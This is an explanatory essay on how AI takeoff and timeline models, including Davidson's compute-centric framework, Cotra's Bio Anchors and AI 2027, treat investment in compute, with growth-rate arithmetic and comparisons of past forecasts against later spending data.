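# How AI takeoff models treat investment: the rise of spending on compute and what sets its pace

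## Why do takeoff models need an assumption about spending?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating a modest share of the world's cognitive work to automating all of it. Researchers build models of takeoff to estimate when it might come and how long it might last. Many of these models tie progress in AI to compute, the amount of arithmetic computers do to train and run AI systems. Compute costs money, so a model that projects compute also has to project how much people will spend on it. That amount depends on what companies, investors and governments decide, and can't be worked out from engineering alone.

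Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined takeoff precisely enough to simulate it. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. At the 20% threshold, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output, because human labour receives about half of the roughly $100 trillion the world produces each year, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines takeoff as beginning much later, at human-level AI, and ending at superintelligence.

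### The effective-compute identity

Developers create an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training run at a given time is the one that uses the most compute. Researchers measure this compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic.

Raw arithmetic is an incomplete measure, because better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Davidson therefore works with effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms become ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, one operation in 2025 counts as ten operations of the 2020 kind. The central identity follows:

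effective compute in the largest run = algorithm efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The last factor breaks down further:

dollars spent on the largest run = world output × share of output spent on AI compute × fraction of that compute used in the run

Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, spends 1% of it on AI compute, and devotes a thousandth of that compute to one run. The run then costs $1 billion. Both equations are true by definition, so a model makes a prediction only if it specifies how each factor will change.

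The factors change by such large multiples that researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or powers of ten. A hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs, and a fivefold increase is about 0.7 OOMs, because 10 to the power 0.7 is about 5.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the growth rate of a quantity is the rate at which its logarithm rises. So, writing g for a growth rate:

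g(effective compute) = g(algorithm efficiency) + g(computation per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

At a continuous growth rate g, a quantity grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. It doubles every ln(2)/g years, or about 0.69 divided by the rate, which is 3.2 years at 22% and about one year at 70%. A continuous rate of 70% is therefore much faster than 70% growth in a company's annual accounts, which means multiplying by 1.7 each year and equals a continuous rate of 53%. Davidson states every rate in the continuous form. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, instead uses yearly multiples in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026). Its figure for growth in training compute, 5x a year, equals a continuous rate of 161%, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

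Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. The speed is the sum of the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, chip efficiency and spending on compute. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek estimates that algorithms improve 2.5x a year, that chips double in efficiency every two years, and that frontier companies' spending on compute almost triples each year. He multiplies these to get about 10x a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM). At that speed, Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs for the distance takes four years to cross. If spending stopped growing, the speed would fall to 0.55 OOMs a year and the same distance would take more than seven years.

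That calculation leaves out the help that AI gives to research, which would shorten both times. It may also understate how long progress would take if spending were frozen. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to discover better algorithms, in which case a spending freeze would slow the algorithms too. The same study judges that obstacles to continued growth in data, chips and electric power can all be overcome until 2030, and names investment as the largest uncertainty.

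### Yearly purchases, the stock of chips and the single run

Published figures on "AI compute" refer to several different amounts, and the differences are large enough to spoil a comparison between models.

Yearly spending buys new chips, while the stock is all the chips that buyers have accumulated and not retired. The stock can therefore grow even when spending doesn't. If a firm spends the same amount every year on 100 identical chips, its stock doubles in the second year, grows by half in the third and by a third in the fourth. Real chips also improve, so a flat budget buys more computation each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) accordingly argues that the world's stock could keep growing for years on flat capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. In a rapid expansion, the stock and yearly additions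 to it grow at similar rates. In 2025 the stock roughly tripled while yearly additions grew 2.7x. The stock can be counted as chips sold or chips running, and the two counts differ because chips take time to install. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, but only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

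The cost of a training run is similarly ambiguous. Analysts usually amortise it, charging the run only for the share of the hardware's working life that it uses. On that basis, Epoch AI puts GPT-3, from 2020, at $2 million, GPT-4, from 2023, at $40 million, and Grok 4, from July 2025, at $500 million. Buying the whole cluster costs far more. *AI in 2030* projects that the hardware for the largest run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, while the amortised cost of an individual model would be in the billions. Comparing one model's cluster price with another's amortised cost therefore gives an error of more than an order of magnitude.

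A single training run also uses only a small part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025, for both serving customers and research. Within research and development, most of the spending goes to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI put only about $500 million of its $5 billion research compute budget for 2024 into the final runs of the models it released. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax.

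The largest training run can grow faster than the world's total computing capacity as long as it uses a small fraction of that total. According to Epoch AI, one frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, so its share can grow at most 40-fold, or 1.6 OOMs. With training runs growing 4x to 5x a year and capacity 2.3x, a run would reach that limit in five to seven years, even if one developer could use every chip in the world.

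Whole companies face the same limit sooner. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and its rival Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. Continuing to grow 4x a year after that would require the world's capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. A model therefore needs an assumption about total spending once the companies' share has little room left to rise, because further growth in their compute then depends mostly on that total.

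### How much past growth came from spending

Training compute equals spending multiplied by computation per dollar, so its growth can be divided between bigger budgets and cheaper computation. Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5x a year, while training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. On a log scale, spending accounts for ln(3.5)/ln(5), or 78%, of the growth. The other 22% comes from cheaper computation, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.43x as much computation each year as the year before.

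Epoch AI measured that last quantity separately, using the chips sold in each quarter since 2023, and found similar growth of 1.49x a year (90% confidence interval 1.36x to 1.66x). Compute grew 5x a year, so cheaper computation accounts for between 19% and 31% of that growth on a log scale. Computation per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A model that assumes smooth hardware progress will miss that pattern, though this matters little over several years.

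A breakdown by physical cause gives much the same answer. Epoch AI calculates that since 2018, developers of the largest models have used 1.69x more chips each year, trained for 1.53x longer, and used chips that were 1.41x faster. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they make up 73% of the growth. Spending also accounts for part of the rest, because faster chips cost more apiece. Korinek attributes three quarters of the growth to spending. Compute that doubles every six months grows 16-fold in two years. Chips supply a factor of two, so spending must supply a factor of eight, or three of the four doublings. He assumes the historical pace of chip improvement rather than measuring it.

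Epoch AI's longer series would put spending's share of compute growth lower, at 59%. They show training compute growing 4.4x a year since 2010 and the cost of large runs growing 2.4x a year. Together, those rates imply that computation per dollar improved 1.83x a year, far above the roughly 1.3x that Epoch AI gives as the historical rate for AI chips. The mismatch probably arises because the cost data begin only in 2016 and cover a different set of models. About three quarters is the better estimate, though public data on the compute behind leading models have been sparse since early 2025.

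When algorithms are included, Korinek's growth rates imply that spending supplied about 45% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms 40% and better chips 15%. Spending is still the largest contributor, but it also has the clearest limit. If a training run costs $500 million and that cost grows 3.5x a year, it reaches $1 trillion, about 1% of world output, in about six years. Extrapolating the trend works for a few years and then gives absurd results, so a takeoff model needs an assumption about how spending growth slows.

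### What the modeller has to choose

Any spending rule specifies four things: what triggers faster spending, how fast spending then grows, where that growth stops, and who pays. The trigger can be a date, a level of AI capability, or a profit forecast. Spending can then grow at a constant rate or at one that responds to events. Growth usually stops when spending reaches a cap, set as a share of world output.

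Takeoff models often leave out who funds the investment. Davidson mentions AI companies that reinvest their revenue and outside investors who are won over by impressive demonstrations, but simulates neither in detail and calls the resulting assumptions about investment "hacky". The omission matters because the source of the money affects how much can be spent and for how long. A company that relies on its revenue can only briefly spend more than its customers pay it. Investors can fund spending years before the revenue arrives, but they can also change their minds and stop.

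The pace and the cap together determine how long spending can go on outrunning the economy. If the share of world output spent on AI compute starts at s and grows at a continuous rate g, it reaches a cap c after T years, where

T = ln(c/s)/g

A share that rises from 1% to a cap of 10% grows tenfold. Epoch AI puts total AI capital expenditure in 2026 close to the 1% starting point. At continuous growth of 22% a year, Davidson's guess for the growth of worldwide spending on AI compute, the rise takes 10.5 years (ln 10 / 0.22). At 70% a year, it takes 3.3 years.

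Small errors in interpreting the inputs change these answers a lot. If the 70% is an ordinary annual increase, the continuous rate is 53% and the rise takes 4.3 years. If the 22% is the growth rate of spending in dollars rather than of the share, the modeller must first subtract the growth of the economy. With world output growing at 3%, the share grows at 19% and the rise takes about 12 years.

The growth rate doesn't affect how much compute the rise in spending adds. Going from 1% to 10% of world output multiplies compute by 10, and going to 100%, which is impossible, would multiply it by 100. Doubling the cap to 20% allows one more doubling of compute, which takes 3.2 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster. When the share reaches the cap, its term in the sum drops to zero, and the largest run can then grow only through a bigger world economy, cheaper computation, better algorithms,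 and any further concentration of the world's chips on one model.

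## What happens if spending follows a fixed schedule?

Under the simplest spending rule, the modeller sets each year's budget in advance, and the simulation uses that budget whether its AI is earning trillions or has stopped improving. Economists call such an input exogenous because it comes from outside the model.

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built an influential forecast this way in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated, largely by comparison with the human brain, how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. She then forecast the price of compute, the efficiency of algorithms, and the budget for the largest training run to work out when a developer could afford the training. Her median date was 2050.

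### The Bio Anchors schedule

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives Cotra's spending numbers and her reasons for them. The budget for the largest training run doubles about every six months until it reaches $1 billion (in 2020 dollars) in 2025. It then doubles roughly every two years and reaches about $100 billion by 2040. (A hundredfold rise in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, and Hadshar reports 2.5 from the model itself.) Growth slows as the budget nears a cap of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest national economy. From then on, the budget grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the cap is roughly $200 billion. Davidson also places the slowdown there. Davidson's own model allows a larger maximum, which is one reason it gives earlier dates.

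Cotra reached the 2040 figure by estimating how much money a company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and Cotra guessed that one of them could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project this promising. With salaries, data and smaller experiments included, the whole project would cost between 2 and 10 times as much as the final run. That left about $100 billion for the final run.

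To set the cap, Cotra looked at the largest technology projects the US government had paid for. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. The cap of 1% is below both figures, but it covers only a single training run. Cotra's own ratio implies that the whole project would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP, and most of that range is above Apollo's share.

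### How the schedule has fared

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was close. Grok 4, the most expensive run among the Epoch AI estimates above, cost about $500 million in July 2025, which is half of her figure, or somewhat less after inflation. Spending rose later than she expected. She thought it quite likely that some developer would complete a run costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 for about $40 million. Her forecasts also covered runs that companies never release, which outsiders can't check.

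A rival set of forecasts did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests. About 30 of the superforecasters answered the question on training costs. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their later answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. Many had applied a modest multiplier to the costs they knew of. Some noted that costs had been stuck around $10 million for years, or that technology companies were cutting back. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, but hadn't announced it. Anyone who extrapolates from published runs starts from old data, and Cotra avoided part of that problem by starting from what companies could afford. Hadshar found that, of all the inputs to Cotra's model, the doubling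 time of spending contributed most to the difference between the results from the two sets of forecasts.

After 2025, Cotra's Bio Anchors schedule looks much too slow. Its spending doubles every two to two and a half years, which is growth of 1.3x to 1.4x a year, while Epoch AI puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. If the cost of a training run started at $500 million in mid-2025 and grew 3.5x a year, it would overtake the schedule in spring 2026 and reach $100 billion in late 2029, more than ten years before the schedule does. At 2.4x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's longer series, it would reach $100 billion in 2031. Both dates assume constant growth, so they also rely on fixed schedules, though much steeper ones.

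But spending was not the main reason Bio Anchors gave such a late date. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, uses John Crox's comparison of the report's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but she projected that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Her spending forecast was more accurate on the level budgets had reached by 2025 than on the growth after that.

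### The compute path in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its compute numbers come from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, which derived spending from how many chips manufacturers could make and what those chips would cost.

Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory set the pace through 2027. Suppliers had reportedly expanded both about 2.5x in 2024 and planned on roughly 1.6x a year after that. Dean guessed that they would beat their plans and reach 2x, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gives 1.65x a year. Chips also improve by 1.35x a year, so the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to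 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that stock grows about 1.5x a year, so its own compute grows 3.4x a year.

Dean projects slower growth in compute after 2027, when AI chips would take up as much as 40% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips. Growth in chip production then slows to about 1.25x a year. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, the world's compute would grow 1.7x a year and double every 16 months instead of every ten.

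Some of the numbers can now be checked, taking OpenAI as the leading company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The other figures in the last column are Epoch AI estimates from the previous section.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
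| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | about $17 billion |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | roughly $1 trillion |

The forecast for 2025 was very accurate. By 2026, the world was spending about as much on AI compute as Dean had forecast for 2027, although some of the extra money may have gone to higher prices or to buildings and power for later years. The forecast that the leading company would use 10 gigawatts of electricity by December 2027 is close to OpenAI's internal forecast, which is in the low double digits.

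Dean describes the production and distribution numbers as relatively independent of the scenario. This is strange because AI is speeding up AI research 2,000-fold by the last quarter of 2027, yet chip output follows the same curve as before. Automated design adds only a little. The average new chip is 2.4 times as good as an H100 for its size, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. Dean projects the leading company's revenue from a separate trend, so halving it would not change the compute. That revenue rises from $14 billion in 2025 to $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, overtaking the company's compute bill in 2026.

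Assuming a fixed spending schedule is defensible over two or three years, because new chip factories take years to build and extra money can't speed that up much. The assumption is harder to defend over longer periods, but other forecasters have already extended the projections further. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which runs to 2031, draws heavily on Dean's projections, so any errors in them affect it too.

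### Slower inputs in the AI Futures Model

The same group described a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025). The model still takes the leading project's compute and the size of its human workforce as year-by-year inputs, but both now grow more slowly than in AI 2027. The modellers see a significant chance that growth will slow soon as companies reach limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruiting.

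The change had a moderate effect. With median settings, the model's date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers at far greater speed, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The modellers attribute about one year of the delay to slower growth in compute and labour together, about two years to AI helping less with research before that milestone, and the rest to other changes in the model. Spending therefore explains less than a year of the delay, because the year attributed to compute and labour also reflects limits other than spending.

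There are other ways to set a schedule in which growth slows. Epoch AI proposes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time, the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and having it. A stock that triples annually takes 2.1 years to grow tenfold, so an extra year cuts its growth to about 2.1x a year. Training runs could still grow 5x a year for another year or two, because developers can give them a larger share of the stock. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its schedule on OpenAI's forecast of its own compute spending.

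### Extrapolating investment to 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop, and examines what that would require. On that basis, the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. The cluster needed to train them would cost $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. This matches Cotra's cap, but her cap is for a single training run, and the cluster would train many models.

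Unlike Cotra, Epoch AI checks the projection against revenue. The income of frontier AI companies had been growing 3x a year, and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. For example, a developer that earned $10 billion in 2025 would earn $270 billion in 2028 at that rate, but would need growth of only 1.8x a year to reach $200 billion in 2030. The projected cluster is thus affordable even if revenue growth slows considerably, though the same revenue must also pay for staff, research and serving customers. Epoch AI adds that if AI raised productivity across the economy, it would be worth trillions and justify substantial investment.

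This tests whether the extrapolation is plausible, but the compute path doesn't depend on the answer. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for spending to depart from the trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. It presents these as caveats to a single projection. Elsewhere, its projections of how many large models developers will train by 2030 include both conservative and aggressive scenarios for investment in the largest training run.

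### Arguments for and against a schedule

A schedule is easy to check. Cotra wrote down a dollar figure for a particular year, so anyone could later compare it with the cost of a training run. When spending depends on the simulated abilities of AI, a wrong budget could come from a bad assumption about investors or about AI, and it is hard to tell which. The AI Futures modellers say a main reason to build models is that readers can see the guesses behind a forecast and replace those they reject.

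A fixed schedule may not avoid the need for a theory of investors. Cotra's spending figure for 2040 assumes that a company has already reached billion-dollar training runs and has an enormous incentive to spend because a transformative model is within reach. She also expected AI companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI progress continued. Her budget therefore describes what investors would do if AI were going well, but the model applies it to every future, including those in which AI disappoints.

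A fixed spending schedule distorts the spread of forecast dates more than the middle of the range. Suppose a budget doubles every two years. After six years, it is 8 times its starting size in every simulated future. If investors instead doubled it every year when AI paid off and froze it when AI didn't, it would be 64 times its starting size in the first case and unchanged in the second. A fixed schedule therefore assigns too little compute to futures where AI is succeeding and too much to those where it is failing, which makes very early and very late dates look less likely than they should.

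Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a related criticism of Bio Anchors, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single fixed values for how fast compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve, when she should have used distributions that change over time. Giving spending a range of possible growth rates would partly help, by widening the spread of forecast dates. But unless faster spending growth tends to accompany more successful AI in the model, it would still miss how one drives the other.

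In most of the AI Futures modellers' simulations, the majority of progress towards advanced AI comes from software, so an error in the compute path has a limited effect on the forecasts. The modellers also adjust for what the model omits, including AI's effects on hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The model gives a 43% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. One of the modellers, Eli, raises this to 60%, in large part because of these omissions. Another, Daniel, would treat revenue growth of 4x or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growth of 2x or less as evidence for later ones. Success can therefore still change their forecasts, but through the modellers' judgement, which readers can't inspect as they can an equation.

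## What is the wake-up parameter, and how does it work?

In the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Davidson designed and Epoch AI coded, investors change their behaviour once, when AI reaches a set level of ability. Davidson calls this change "wake-up". Before wake-up, investment in AI grows at roughly its recent pace. Afterwards, companies, investors and governments understand how much AI could be worth, and investment grows about as fast as Davidson thinks industry could absorb it.

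At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, and from that the percentage of tasks that AI could automate. Once the percentage reaches the wake-up threshold, the faster growth rates apply. The program then updates the number of chips, their quality, the algorithms and the size of the economy. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the three core formulas, which describe how labour, capital and compute produce goods and services, hardware research and software research.

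Wake-up changes four growth rates, all of them continuous. The last column gives either the range outside which a value would surprise Davidson or the range he finds conceivable.

| What grows | Yearly growth after wake-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute worldwide | 22% | 10% to 40% |
| Fraction of the world's compute in the largest run | 72%, until the fraction reaches about 10% | 55% to 450% |
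| Inputs to hardware research | 17% (about 4% before) | 8% to 35% |
| Inputs to software research | 25% (about 20% before) | 15% to 40% |

### The trigger

Wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. If 20% of tasks are worth $10 trillion a year, 6% are worth about $3 trillion. The threshold can be met before firms deploy the AI, so investors in the model can respond before most of the revenue arrives.

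Davidson offers 6% as a best guess. The argument for having a wake-up is stronger than the argument for that number. The first part of his full *Takeoff speeds report* compares the tens of trillions of dollars a year that AI could add to the economy, well before it can do every task, with what people were spending on it in about 2022. The market for AI chips was probably about $20 billion a year, and the whole semiconductor industry spent about $70 billion on research. Davidson inferred from these small budgets that governments and investors greatly underestimated AI, though they already knew it mattered. He argued that they would have to notice by the time AI was producing trillions, and that impressive demonstrations would probably convince them much earlier. In 2023 he judged that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, which put wake-up some way in the future.

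Wake-up happens when AI can do 6% of tasks, before takeoff begins at 20%. In the model's best-guess settings, AI that can do 20% of tasks requires about 20 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 6%. At the growth rates that follow wake-up, compute rises that much in about two years. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer suggested measuring takeoff from wake-up so that readers would have one fewer milestone to remember, but Davidson kept the two separate.

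### The evidence for 22%

After wake-up, Davidson expects chip supply to limit the growth of compute, because buyers will want more chips than factories can make. The 22% growth rate is his estimate of how fast the world could expand chip production when it is trying hard. He treats "dollars spent on compute" as roughly the number of chips and ignores any rise in their price. If a boom raised chip prices, spending would grow faster than 22% even with production growing at exactly that rate.

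He looked for industries that had expanded quickly and took a rough range from each.

| Evidence | Observed growth | What Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5% to 20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15% to 30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20% to 45% | 20% to 30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 2 to 5 years, or 14% to 35% if the number of factories doubles in that time | 10% to 25% |

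Davidson gave the first row the least weight, because weak demand may have held the industry back. TSMC is a better guide to growth under strong demand, since one company can take customers from its rivals. Its capital expenditure grew 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, so higher prices probably don't explain all of its revenue growth. But its workforce grew only 8% a year, and Davidson doubts that output could grow 30% a year for long with so little growth in staff. TSMC could also hire experts from competitors, which the industry as a whole can't do.

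The munitions figures show what governments can achieve when cost hardly matters. American output grew as much as 80% a year, though from a low base. Much of this growth came from refitting existing factories, and nobody can refit a car plant to make advanced chips. The factory estimate is also optimistic, because it assumes that the staff of each existing factory can help build another while training people to run it.

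The midpoints of the last three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. Davidson calls the estimates in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data" and says one significant figure would suit them better than two. The range of 10% to 40% is a fairer summary of the evidence, but it is very wide, since production doubles every seven years at 10% and every 21 months at 40%.

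Davidson also had a figure of about 30% for growth in the AI chip market, but didn't use it because AI chips were displacing other chips on existing production lines. That is a good reason for the long run, but for a few years displacement can add AI compute faster than building factories does. The FTM partly accounts for this through its second growth rate, which is the growth in the fraction of the world's compute that goes into one training run.

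### The fraction used in the largest run

Davidson estimates that one run could realistically use at most about 10% of a year's worldwide computation, for example by using 30% of the world's compute for four months.

To find how far the fraction could rise, Davidson used an estimate by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a year. Davidson thought this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A tenth of Lohn's estimate is roughly 1,000 times, or 3 OOMs above, the largest publicly known run in July 2022. The fraction would have less room to rise later in the decade, because Davidson expected spending on the largest run to rise 400-fold by 2030 while the world's compute grew about fivefold. That removes nearly 2 of the 3 OOMs, so the toy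 calculation below uses 1 OOM.

The speed of the rise is even less certain. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, a continuous growth rate of 210% a year. Davidson subtracted 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and 30 for a growing supply of chips, and attributed the remaining 150% to growth in the fraction. He expected slower growth in future, because engineers would have to make far more chips work together on one model and manufacturers would have to switch production from other chips to AI chips. He thought the fraction could conceivably rise 100-fold in a year or take four years to rise tenfold.

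Much of this room for growth may already be used up. Epoch AI estimates that one frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed AI compute, so that share could rise only fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, before reaching Davidson's 10%. The comparison is rough because the two figures count different sets of chips.

### Research budgets and the delay in hardware

The other two rates concern research. Wake-up makes hardware research grow much faster, but several years pass before this has much effect on chips.

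Davidson's guess of 17% for growth in hardware research rests on cases where governments or companies expanded research quickly:

- American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and civilian research 17% from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, from a small base.
- Research spending from 2016 to 2021 grew 19% a year at Nvidia and 17% at ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips. At TSMC it grew only 4% to 5%.
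- Research inputs in other fields have typically grown 2% to 10% a year.

He chose a figure towards the high end because demand would be enormous and physicists, materials scientists and people in finance could move into the field. As evidence that scientists will change subject, he notes that the number of papers related to covid-19 rose nearly a hundredfold in the first half of 2020. He doubts that the newcomers contributed as much as the existing experts, so the rise in papers is weak support for a rate that has to last for years.

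Davidson next models how research improves chips. He uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on all the research done so far and each improvement is harder to find than the last. From 2006 to 2022, computation per dollar of graphics chips grew 28% a year, while cumulative research inputs grew 5.4% a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative research yields roughly 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar. The ratio was 7.1 from 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 from 2008 to 2018. The FTM lowers it further as chips approach physical limits.

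At first sight, research growth of 17% implies that computation per dollar will grow 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, a year. But the 17% applies to each year's research, and progress depends on the cumulative total, which grows at the rate

growth of cumulative research = this year's research / all research so far

If research has long grown 5% a year, the cumulative total equals 20 years of research at the current pace. If growth then jumps to 17%, the yearly amount nearly doubles after four years, but the total rises only to about 26 years' worth at the original pace and is growing 7.7% a year. The total's growth rate passes 10% only after about eight years. Computation per dollar therefore grows 26% a year at wake-up, 40% after four years and 55% after eight, so most of the benefit from faster research growth arrives late in takeoff or after it.

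Wake-up increases the growth of software research less, because it was already growing fast. Davidson used Tamay Besiroglu's counts of researchers publishing machine-learning papers, adjusted for salaries. These suggest that research inputs grew 20% a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson thought these figures overstated the growth in real effort, so he took 20% as the existing rate and raised it to 25% after wake-up.

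To estimate how much that effort improves algorithms, he used ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, which is a rate of 52% a year. Dividing this by the 20% growth in research gives about 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research. He halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who reasoned that researchers improve faster on a test with quick feedback than on a task nobody has done. After wake-up, research grows 25% a year, so algorithms improve by 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, a year.

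The model's rate of algorithmic improvement is probably the least accurate number in the set. Wake-up raises it only from 25% to 31%. Korinek's estimate that algorithms improve 2.5x a year is a continuous rate of 92%, about three times the rate after wake-up. The choice of starting rate therefore matters much more than how investors respond.

### The eight-year calculation

Davidson combines the rates in a toy calculation that leaves out any help from AI. He says it shows roughly how fast takeoff would be if people used AI only for demonstrations. For the distance, he uses his best guess of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

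The rising fraction supplies 1 OOM. More chips, better chips and better algorithms have to supply the other 3, and together they add about 0.4 OOMs a year:

3 OOMs / 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years

He rounds this to eight. The rise in the fraction adds no extra time, because it happens while the other factors are growing. At 72% a year, the fraction rises tenfold in 3.2 years. Total growth is about 0.7 OOMs a year during that period, then falls back to about 0.4.

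The 0.4 already allows for the slow start in hardware. At wake-up, the three rates are 22% for chips, 26% for computation per dollar and 31% for algorithms. They add up to 79%, or 0.34 OOMs a year. Computation per dollar speeds up as research accumulates, and its average over 7.5 years is 39%, which brings the total to 92%, or 0.40 OOMs. The four contributions are then:

| Source of growth over 7.5 years | OOMs |
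|---|---|
| Larger fraction of the world's compute in one run | 1.0 |
| More chips | 0.7 |
| Better chips | 1.3 |
| Better algorithms | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.0 |

Better chips and algorithms contributed about 2.3 of the 4 OOMs, and would still have contributed about 1.7 if hardware and software research had kept growing at their old rates. Faster research after wake-up therefore accounts for only about 0.6 OOMs. Wake-up works mainly by increasing the number of chips and the fraction of them used in the largest run.

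Without AI automation, the full simulation gives about 12 years instead of eight, because it includes complications that the toy calculation ignores. For example, newly designed chips take time to manufacture, and researchers working in parallel tend to duplicate effort. The simulation also tracks the stock of chips separately from yearly production, and the stock responds more slowly when production speeds up. Adding automation cuts the 12 years to about five, because AI takes over part of the research and raises economic output.

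Human investment matters most in the early part of this period. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate of AI's contribution to research equals the share of tasks automated times the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks in software research, AI's contribution grows 25% a year, as fast as the human contribution. The two also grow equally fast in hardware research when AI does about a quarter of the tasks. For spending on compute, Davidson puts the share at about 45%. All three figures would be somewhat higher if he allowed for bottlenecks, which are tasks AI can't yet do that hold up the rest.

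### Which values the final model uses

Anyone who tries to reproduce the FTM from Davidson's documents will find that several numbers conflict. The reviewer said that different sections seemed to have been written "organically" over time, each with a slightly different framework, and these conflicts support that view.

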